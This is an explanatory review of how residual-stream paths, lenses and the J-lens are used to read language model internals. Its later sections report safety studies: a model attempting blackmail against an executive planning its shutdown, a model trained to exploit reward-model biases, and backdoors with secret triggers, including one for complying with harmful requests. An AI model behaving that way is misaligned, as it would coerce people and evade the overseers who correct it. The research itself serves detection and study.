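Euclidean competitor counts have a related problem. While the state is much shorter than the endpoints, the nearest endpoints are mostly the shortest ones, almost regardless of direction. The final normalisation discards the endpoint's length, so this ranking has little to do with the prediction. Cosine distance seems better here, although it still depends on the choice of coordinates.

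### Why a straight path could never admit a new rival

Mudarisov and colleagues also prove that a path leading straight to its endpoint can only lose competitors. For an endpoint y and an alternative y_j, define the margin

m_j(x) = ‖x − y_j‖² − ‖x − y‖² = 2x · (y − y_j) + ‖y_j‖² − ‖y‖².

The alternative is a competitor when the margin is negative. The margin changes at a constant rate along a straight line because ‖x‖² cancels. At the endpoint it equals ‖y − y_j‖², which cannot be negative. So if an alternative is outside the competitor set at some point on the line, its margin is zero or positive there and at the endpoint, and therefore everywhere in between. The same argument works for cosine distance with x · (u − u_j) as the margin, where u and u_j are the unit vectors in the directions of y and y_j.

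The toy model's path bends, and the state can start closest to its own endpoint but become closer to another context's endpoint along the way. The path ends at (2, 1). Suppose another context's path ends at (2, 0.5). At the embedding, (0.5, 1), the state is 1.50 from its own endpoint and 1.58 from the other. The attention update then moves the state to (2, 0.5), exactly the other context's endpoint, and the MLP update moves it to (2, 1).

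In the real models, new competitors entered under cosine distance even at depths where the average number of competitors was falling, most persistently in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The layers therefore revise earlier comparisons instead of removing alternatives from a fixed list. This finding depends on the metric, because under Euclidean distance few competitors entered and most of the change came near the final layers. It also doesn't show that the model represents a set of candidates.

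It is less surprising that the paths bend. If a path were straight, each update would add to the stream's component along the direction of travel, so later updates could not all be perpendicular to the stream.

### What different paths have in common

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied thousands of paths together in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks and ran them through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The paths formed a tight bundle around a common route. This route comes from training. With random weights throughout the model, the paths were straight and almost parallel. The paths stopped at layer 12 when only the second half of the model had random weights.

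Sarfati and colleagues approximated the movement between two layers by rotating and stretching the whole cloud of points, then adding Gaussian noise. The variance of the noise grew by about 20% per layer. Even without the noise, a linear classifier could barely tell the extrapolated points from the real ones (46–61% accuracy). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rotation and stretch come from the singular vectors and singular values of the two real clouds, which guarantees that the extrapolated cloud has the same overall shape as the real one.

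For a single prediction, the noise term matters most. It covers everything that distinguishes one path from the others, and Sarfati and colleagues suggest that it contains the meaning of the text. Random strings of tokens also followed a path close to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer.

### Three phases in the readout

Lombardo and colleagues looked for stages along the path in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they fitted a linear map called a trained lens, which replaces the intermediate state h with (I + A)h + b so that W_U can decode it (the next section explains how). The input-side singular vectors of the correction matrix A give the directions in h that the lens corrects most strongly, and the top k of them span what the paper calls the readout subspace. The lens doesn't need to correct directions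 that W_U can already decode, so this subspace may not contain all the predictive information.

The researchers used principal angles to compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to k angles. Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first angle is zero and the second is the tilt between them. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles.

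The similarity score is the average cosine, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces also score above 0. If each takes up 10% of the dimensions, the squared cosines average 0.1.

In all eight models, the similarity between neighbouring layers rose, levelled off and then fell. Lombardo and colleagues divided the layers into three phases at the points where this trend changed.

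| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| Similarity of neighbouring subspaces | Rises | Near its peak | Falls |
| Effective rank of the updates | Below its peak | Peaks | Falls in 7 of 8 models |
| Trained lens ranks the final token first | About 20–35% | Rises to about 56% | Rises further |
| W_U alone ranks the final token first | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

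Effective rank is a soft count of the directions along which vectors vary. The effective rank of the residual stream itself rose through phase 1 and then levelled off, except for a modest dip in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most of the extra layers in larger models were in the middle phase, which grew by 0.89 layers for each layer added in the Qwen2.5 family and by 0.62 in OLMo2.

Lombardo and colleagues interpret the phases as gathering candidate tokens, choosing one, and converting it into a form that W_U can decode. The consistent percentages make the evidence for the boundaries look stronger than it is. The method locates one bend in each half of the network, so it always returns three phases. The lens's accuracy also rises smoothly across both boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation is purely correlational.

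Sarfati and colleagues provide independent support for the idea that the last layers work differently. Their rotate-and-stretch approximation failed at the last layer of Mistral 7B and of two Llama 3.2 models, with errors much larger than expected.

Some causal evidence also supports stages, though not these boundaries. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question and replaced the state at the answer position with the same layer's state from a sentiment question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later one. The switch usually came within the first half of the model, far from the later of the two boundaries in the table.

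### How much of the early signal is word-pair statistics?

Lombardo and colleagues found that the trained lens often ranks the final token first after just one layer. They report this for about 20% of positions in their introduction and 28–33% in their results. They take it as evidence that the model holds candidate tokens in superposition from the start. A simpler explanation is that the lens has learned which tokens tend to follow the current one.

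Like a model with no layers, a lens applied to the embedding can do no better than a table of word pairs. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for small sets of weights that reproduce word-pair predictions when every other weight outside the embeddings and normalisation is set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights were enough to produce surprisals (the negative log-probabilities of the actual next tokens) that correlated at 0.959 with those of a word-pair model. These weights were concentrated in the first MLP block, and the first layer sharply rotated the stream towards the vectors that represent next tokens.

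The lens's early predictions also reflect overall token frequency. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the lens's top tokens at layer 1 were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Across their four models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early top tokens. The 20–40% that remained is close to Lombardo and colleagues' figure for layer 1, which suggests that common words and common word pairs could account for much of it. Scoring a word-pair table on the same positions would show how much.

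The figure also varies widely between studies. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that a trained lens was accurate for only 3.5% of tokens at the embedding and 9.0% after the first layer of a 12-layer model. Part of the gap may come from how accuracy is measured, since the lens's prediction can be compared with the actual next token or with the model's own final choice, which is easier to match.

### How many dimensions does the path use?

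Estimates range from about four to several hundred, largely because they count different things.

Sarfati and colleagues kept only the K strongest singular directions after each layer and measured how much the output changed. With 256 of the 1,024 directions kept, the KL divergence between the original and truncated outputs was about 10% of its value for unrelated inputs. The other 768 directions are still needed because the strongest directions rotate from layer to layer. The paths lie near a curved surface that spans the whole space over the course of the network.

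Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, took the states of 18 models, removed the prediction direction (the unembedding direction of the token the model ends up choosing), and applied PCA to what was left. Guda counted dimensions with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along each axis. The ratio equals n when n variances are equal and the rest are zero. For the leading group of axes, it averaged 3.97 in ten instruction-tuned models and was unrelated to the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions.

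However, this figure comes from 224 variants of only 14 questions, each with a one-token answer. On open-ended prompts the average was 13.6, still unrelated to width. So the figure reflects the variety of the prompts at least as much as a limit on what the model can read out.

Guda also found that the prediction direction lies about 84° from the main axes of variation on the constrained prompts, falling to 73° at the last layer. A PCA plot of the path can therefore miss the direction that matters most for the output. Guda takes the near-right angle as a sign that models keep other variation away from the prediction. But random directions in a space with this many dimensions would be even closer to perpendicular, so the angle alone doesn't support that explanation.

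Scrambling the leading axes changed the generated text immediately, and scrambling the next group changed it several tokens later. These results are causal, but the leading axes also carry the most variation, so scrambling them probably disturbs the state more.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, treated all the token positions within one prompt as a cloud of points. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe such a cloud locally. A curve that winds through hundreds of directions would have a high effective rank but an intrinsic dimension of 1. The researchers estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing the distances from each point to its second- and fourth-nearest neighbours. In D dimensions, the number of points within a distance ρ grows as ρ^D, so the fourth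 neighbour is about 2^(1/D) times as far away as the second. A ratio of 1.07 indicates about ten dimensions.

Viswanathan and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension for 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. Prompts with a higher dimension tended to have a higher average surprisal, which is the model's prediction loss, and this correlation was already present in early layers. They point out that the last layer's states map linearly to logits, so a higher-dimensional cloud of states can produce more spread-out predictions. That helps explain the correlation at the end of the network, but the early correlation may simply mean that harder text produces both a more complex cloud and a higher loss.

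Whether shuffling a prompt's tokens raises or lowers intrinsic dimension can depend on which vectors go into the cloud. Shuffling raised the dimension when the cloud held the tokens of a single prompt. In earlier work that Viswanathan and colleagues cite, the cloud held the last token from each of many prompts, and shuffling lowered the dimension.

### Does a harder task make the path bend more?

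*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) measures curvature as the average angle between one layer's update and the next. For multi-step reasoning prompts, it was 0.71–0.83 radians (41–48°) in three models, compared with 0.27–0.31 radians (15–18°) for small changes of wording, such as "cat" and "a cat". The paper suggests that curvature could indicate how much computation a task requires.

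The evidence for this is thin. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and there were only 30 short prompts of each kind. The caption of a figure on ambiguous words mentions "mock data", so it is unclear to what extent the paper's numbers come from real runs. The paper also reports three phases, but it defines their boundaries as a quarter and three quarters of the depth, so they can't confirm the phases that Lombardo and colleagues found.

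The small angles are also hard to reconcile with updates that are nearly perpendicular to the residual stream. If each update turned by only 17° from the last, the stream would soon point the same way as the updates. The mismatch may arise because Pandey and colleagues averaged the states over all positions in a prompt, which removes much of the token-specific information. In models with random weights, the difference between the kinds of prompt almost disappeared, so the effect seems to depend on training. But a reasoning problem differs from "a cat" in length, vocabulary and syntax as well as difficulty, and the experiment doesn't separate these factors.

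## Can an intermediate vector be read as words?

An intermediate vector has as many entries as the final one, so a researcher can also multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U and see which words score highest. Whether those words mean anything depends on how the remaining layers would have changed the vector. A lens is a map from an intermediate vector to scores over the vocabulary, and the three main lenses differ in how they treat the remaining layers.

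### Three lenses

The logit lens leaves the remaining layers out. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and its formula is

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation. At the last layer, this is the model's own output. At earlier layers, it works only if the layer stores a concept along the direction that W_U uses for it. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out, only the last layers have to align with W_U, and earlier ones can use whatever directions suit the layers that read them. They also summarise tests that Belrose and colleagues ran in 2023. The logit lens favoured certain tokens, was unreliable in early layers, and failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

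Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens instead, which has the same form as the trained lens behind Lombardo and colleagues' three phases:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm((I + A_l)h + b_l)).

For each layer l, training adjusts the matrix A_l and the constant vector b_l until the result matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They did not fit anything to the output. They measured how a small change to the vector at layer l and position t changes the final vector at that position and at every later one. To first order, a Jacobian matrix describes this effect, and they averaged it over many contexts:

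J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)).

The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, which gives one d × d matrix per layer. Each sequence takes d backward passes (batched in practice), but once the matrices are computed, a readout takes a single matrix multiplication. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier.

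A two-dimensional example shows how the logit lens and the J-lens can disagree. The unembedding vector of "Paris" is (1, 0) and that of "France" is (0, 1). A middle layer's vector is h = (0, 1), and J swaps the two coordinates. The logit lens compares h directly with the unembedding vectors, so its top word is "France". The J-lens first computes Jh = (1, 0), so its top word is "Paris". With gains of 1, RMSNorm stretches h and Jh to length √2, and each lens gives its top word a probability of 0.80. If J describes the later layers well, (0, 1) is the direction this layer uses for "Paris".

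Averaging matters because it dilutes effects specific to one prompt while keeping a direction's general effect. The Jacobian of a single prompt could send (0, 1) to (1, 0) for a different reason. After "The capital of France is", the later layers turn the concept of France into the answer "Paris", so a lens built from this prompt alone would hide the intermediate step. If this happens in one prompt out of ten, and (0, 1) is unchanged in the other nine, the average Jacobian sends (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.9), and the J-lens gives "France". Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses in their tests, with modest gains from more.

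### Predicting the output and changing it

The tuned lens and the J-lens both use one matrix per layer. The tuned lens fits its matrix to predict the model's output, while the J-lens computes its matrix from derivatives, which measure how a small change to the activation would affect the output. These can give different results. Suppose that an activation is a single number x and that the later layers compute x³. If x is always 1 or −1, then x³ = x, so a fitted line of slope 1 predicts the output perfectly. But the derivative, 3x², is 3 at both points, so a small change to x changes the output by about three times as much.

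If x follows a standard normal distribution instead, the fitted slope is also 3. This is a case of Stein's lemma, which equates the average derivative with the least-squares slope for Gaussian inputs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out how non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers make the two differ. In a transformer, they can also differ because the output depends on vectors at other positions. A fitted lens can use anything in h that correlates with those vectors, even if changing h would not change the output.

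Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes the tuned lens a poor tool for finding intermediate steps. One prompt required the model to infer the planet Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of depth onwards, with "Mars" lower on the list at best.

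They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. The J-lens found these words most reliably in all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens in two and a substantial lead in four. The tuned lens came last. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

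These tests somewhat favour the J-lens because they count only words that the model is not about to output. In two of the six sets, the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict the next token would not teach it to rank the intermediate word highly. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's output from an intermediate layer, at every depth. The J-lens was the worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. The tuned lens is therefore still the natural choice for measuring how early the output becomes predictable.

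The tuned lens's readouts from early layers need careful interpretation, however. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came only from the constant vector b_l. This vector is the same for every input, so it can raise the scores of common tokens but can't extract more information from the text. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that most top-ranked tokens in early layers are very common words.

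### What is the J-space?

The rows of W_U J_l are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. If w_i is token i's unembedding vector with the normalisation gains folded in, the token's J-lens vector is v_i = J_lᵀ w_i, and its score is v_i · h, apart from the normalisation divisor. In the Paris example, the J-lens vector of "Paris" is (0, 1), the direction in the middle layer that makes the model more likely to output "Paris".

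There are more tokens than dimensions, and the J-lens vectors can usually be combined to give any vector in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors in each combination. They define the J-space as the set of all points Σ_i c_i v_i with nonnegative coefficients c_i, at most k of which are nonzero, where k is usually 25 or less. For each choice of k tokens, these points form a cone, and the J-space is the union of all the cones.

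Without a limit on k, the J-space can fill the whole space and leave no remainder. Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). With k = 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin. The nearest point on them to h = (2, 1) is (2, 0), so the J-space part of h is (2, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). The J-space part accounts for 4/5 of h's squared length. With k = 2, the J-space is three cones that together cover the plane, so the remainder is always zero.

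In a real model, checking every set of k tokens is impossible. Gurnee and colleagues instead use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds J-lens vectors step by step to approximate the activation. The resulting list of words is not unique, because many J-lens vectors are similar.

### Exchanging one concept for another

A word near the top of a lens readout could be a by-product that the model never uses. Most of the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 therefore change the activation and look at what happens to the output. The main tool is a swap. For two J-lens vectors v_s and v_t, put them side by side in a matrix V and compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Then exchange the two coordinates and write the difference back:

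h ← h + V(c_swapped − c).

If v_s and v_t are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the swap turns (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). The component perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

In the simplest experiment, researchers prompted the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens readout just before the model answered, and it named soccer. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, the model named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

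To test whether other directions would have worked as well, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation before the answer to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder, then repeated the swaps with the changes rescaled to the same size. In a second experiment, they used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. They built the vectors for that step from other prompts that imply it.

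| | Naming an item: new word in top five | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |
| Share of variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | Roughly 10–15% |

The small shares of variance are less striking than they look, because in 4,096 dimensions the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would capture about 6% of a random vector. Sonnet 4.5's width is not public, so this is a rough benchmark, but it means the case for the J-space has to rest on the effects of the swaps.

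The first column of the table partly follows from how the researchers built the lens. A J-lens vector is the direction that, on average, raises a word's output score. If the J-space part includes the vector for the concept's own word, the remainder has almost no component along that vector, so we would expect the remainder to have little effect on that word's score.

The second column is better evidence, because the word that changes is not the word the researchers swapped. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The definition of the "ant" vector doesn't mention the number 6, but the vector could still overlap with the one for "6" by accident, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier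 than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the later layers compute the answer from the concept.

On a separate set of 50 two-step questions, swaps succeeded in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The method also worked on a planned rhyme. The model was going to end a couplet with "coming fight", but replacing "fight" with "light" at the start of the line led it to write "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

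A single J-lens vector can serve several computations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, highlights a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. However, countries were the easiest category, with swaps succeeding in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps of number words failed in all 48. Across all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept appeared only weakly in the J-lens readout. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the vectors for number words miss.

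Instructions can also put words into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence about a painting that contained no mention of fruit or numbers. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying, "orange" became the top word at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared first and "seven" at later layers. Mentioning a concept in the prompt had nearly the same effect as telling the model to concentrate on it, so this experiment is only weak evidence of control. However, telling the model to treat the concept as irrelevant did reduce the concept's presence.

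### What fails without the J-space?

A model can do some tasks without using the J-space, even when the J-space contains the relevant information. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model eight passages and swapped the name of each passage's language in the J-space, for example replacing "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. "Spanish" was in the J-lens readout for all four tasks, so a word's presence there does not show that the model is using it for the task.

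For line length, even the presence of number words in the readout depended on the task. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no number words appeared. They did appear when the model was asked how long a line was, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties then changed its answer. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

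The researchers also removed the J-space's contents wholesale. At each position, over a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and set the activation's component along each to zero. They spared words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. The results on 14 tasks fell into two groups:

| Survived even the strongest ablation | Fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
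|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Multi-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD) | Summaries |
| Classifying sentiment | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | Analogies, Caesar ciphers and sonnets |

The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero. The remaining two tasks used the same school maths problems, and the model performed much better under ablation when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

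Gurnee and colleagues interpret the division as one between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The type of output each task requires could also explain most of it. Every task in the left column ends in a label, a choice from a list or a phrase copied from the prompt, while every task in the right column requires the model to produce its own words. Removing directions that promote words could hurt the second kind of task whether or not it involves reasoning. Trivia questions are a good test case because many only require recalling a single fact. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet TriviaQA is in the right column. The maths result supports the original interpretation better, since the problems are the same in both conditions and writing out the steps requires more words.

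### How much does the J-space hold, and in which layers?

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active J-lens vectors by approximating an activation with them, adding one at a time until the next improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. The median count was about 25. These vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

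Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words tend to appear together. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly all the words appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words already read. That count includes any word that ranked highly in at least one layer of the useful range, and a single layer contained only one or two.

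The readouts were not equally useful at all depths. Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into three bands, which they name by analogy with the brain:

- **Sensory band**, up to about 38% of depth. The readouts are mostly noise, and the J-lens vectors lie close to a small subspace.
- **Workspace band**, from about 38% to 92%. The readouts concentrate on a few words, often the same ones at neighbouring positions, and many name concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the output.
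- **Motor band**, the last few layers. The readouts switch to the next token, and all three lenses agree.

The boundaries are approximate because the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and found a more gradual transition in some models. The boundaries are also deeper than the average phase boundaries that Lombardo and colleagues found in open models.

Most of the evidence for the bands comes from the J-lens, so the early boundary could be where the lens starts to work rather than where the model changes. One experiment avoids this problem. The researchers replaced a country's embedding with mixtures of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions, then measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed embeddings. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of depth, it stayed near one country's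 activation or the other's and switched abruptly between them. The model does seem to change at this depth, although the experiment covered only country names.

The researchers also argue that the model's weights favour the J-space. In the workspace band, the next MLP block amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. This follows partly from how the J-lens is defined, because a Jacobian gives the most weight to directions that later layers amplify. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite later work that found the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts.

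Disabling attention heads adds causal evidence. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads in this band that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the readout remained, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

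### Using the readouts to examine and train models

The J-lens takes little enough compute to run over long transcripts, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for reasoning that a model does not write down. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout while the model was still processing the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words of this kind, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The researchers compared these results only with runs without ablation, so it is unclear how much removing the vectors for a similar number of unrelated words would have changed the model's behavior.

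Another test used a model that the researchers' colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The logit lens showed neither word.

The link between possible outputs and silent processing also suggested a training method. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations. They then tested it without interruptions. On a benchmark of reports about fabricated software bugs, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, which gives this experiment a better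 control than the blackmail test had. On a second benchmark, the same kind of ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one of several attempts to overcome this limit. Gurnee and colleagues tried what they call a template lens. They averaged the activations just before a word across many passages, subtracted the average for other words, and multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix. With this lens, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes skips to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This is further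 evidence that the problem comes from both lenses' use of correlations.

A list of words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also leaves out how the concepts relate, and some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the sensory band contains nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the average Jacobian is too crude for layers so far from the output. They also don't explain how a concept enters the J-space, or why the same information enters it for one task but not another. They warn that well-practised misbehaviour could bypass the J-space, so a readout with no sign of misbehaviour does not show that a model is safe.

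### Tests on open models

Anthropic's researchers obtained the central results on the company's own models, whose weights are not public. The company released its code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive demonstration on open-weight models. Anyone can inspect readouts there, but this is an informal check, not a controlled test. Other researchers have begun to apply the method. *U-Space* (2026) uses an average Jacobian to study uncertainty in models with 40 to 64 layers, reading each at two-thirds of its depth. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies the J-lens to Mamba models, which carry information between positions in a recurrent state instead of using attention.

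Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J-lens against the logit lens on the open model Qwen3.5-4B. They trained hidden behaviours into it, such as bringing up whales whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. They extracted directions from the difference between the altered and original models, and checked where each lens ranked a word naming the behaviour among 72,558 candidates.

The J-lens gave mixed results. For directions taken from activations on ordinary text, it raised the best whale-related word from rank 131 to rank 22, but it lowered the best target word from rank 1,540 to rank 4,389 when the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests. For directions taken from the weights, it improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

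The J++-lens, a refined version that Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in an informal LessWrong post, did better. It computes a separate average Jacobian for each of eight clusters of activations, then weights the Jacobians by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. Setting these weights requires labelled examples, which the original J-lens does not need. When used to decode the weight differences, the J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them. Petrowitsch and colleagues used both lenses only to decode directions, so their experiments do not test whether Qwen3.5-4B has a workspace band or depends on a J-space for multi-step questions.

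## Is a concept a direction?

A lens treats each word as a direction in the residual stream. The linear representation hypothesis applies this idea to features in general, including ones that have no single-token name, such as the sentiment of a review. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all rely on this hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022.

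The hypothesis has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form says that networks represent all the features they use as directions. One counterexample is enough to refute this, and researchers have found several. For example, models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form says only that networks represent some features as directions. Many experiments support it, but as Lee and colleagues point out, no experiment could refute it, because it allows for features that aren't directions. It is therefore more useful to ask which features are linear, where in the model, and in what sense.

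### Three senses of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things that researchers mean when they call a concept linear:

- **Subspace.** Pairs of words that differ only in the concept have parallel difference vectors, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man".
- **Measurement.** A linear function of the activation gives the log-odds of the concept, for example that the next word will be French and not English.
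- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

At the last step of the model, the first sense implies the second. Let x be the final normalised vector, and suppose that w_queen − w_king = αb, where b is the shared gender direction and α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. Then

log(p_queen / p_king) = (w_queen − w_king) · x = α b · x,

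so b measures gender for every such pair. A trained probe could give a different vector. If French texts were mostly about men, the probe could use language as a clue to gender, while b would ignore this correlation.

Intervening on a concept requires a second vector, f. Adding f to x changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by α b · f, which should be positive. It should leave the log-odds unchanged for every concept that is "causally separable" from gender, so f must be perpendicular to those concepts' measurement directions. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and from English to Russian are not causally separable, because one word can't make both switches.

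### Reading and writing need different vectors

The vector that writes a concept into an activation is usually not the one that reads it back. Suppose that a model writes two concepts along f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.8, 0.6), with strengths 2 and 3. The activation is

h = 2f₁ + 3f₂ = (2, 0) + (2.4, 1.8) = (4.4, 1.8).

Reading the first concept with f₁ itself gives 4.4, because f₂ overlaps with f₁ and contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A correct probe must be perpendicular to f₂. The vector b₁ = (1, −4/3) meets this condition and gives the correct value, 4.4 − 2.4 = 2.

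| | Strength | Writing vector f | f · h | Reading vector b | b · h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | 4.4 | (1, −4/3) | 2 |
| Concept 2 | 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.6 | (0, 5/3) | 3 |

Writing with a reading vector also fails, because adding b₁ to h raises the first reading by about 2.8 and lowers the second by about 2.2. Adding f₁ instead raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

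The correct probe, b₁, is 5/3 as long as f₁, so it amplifies any noise along its direction. The probes would have to be even longer if the writing vectors of the two concepts overlapped more.

### The causal inner product

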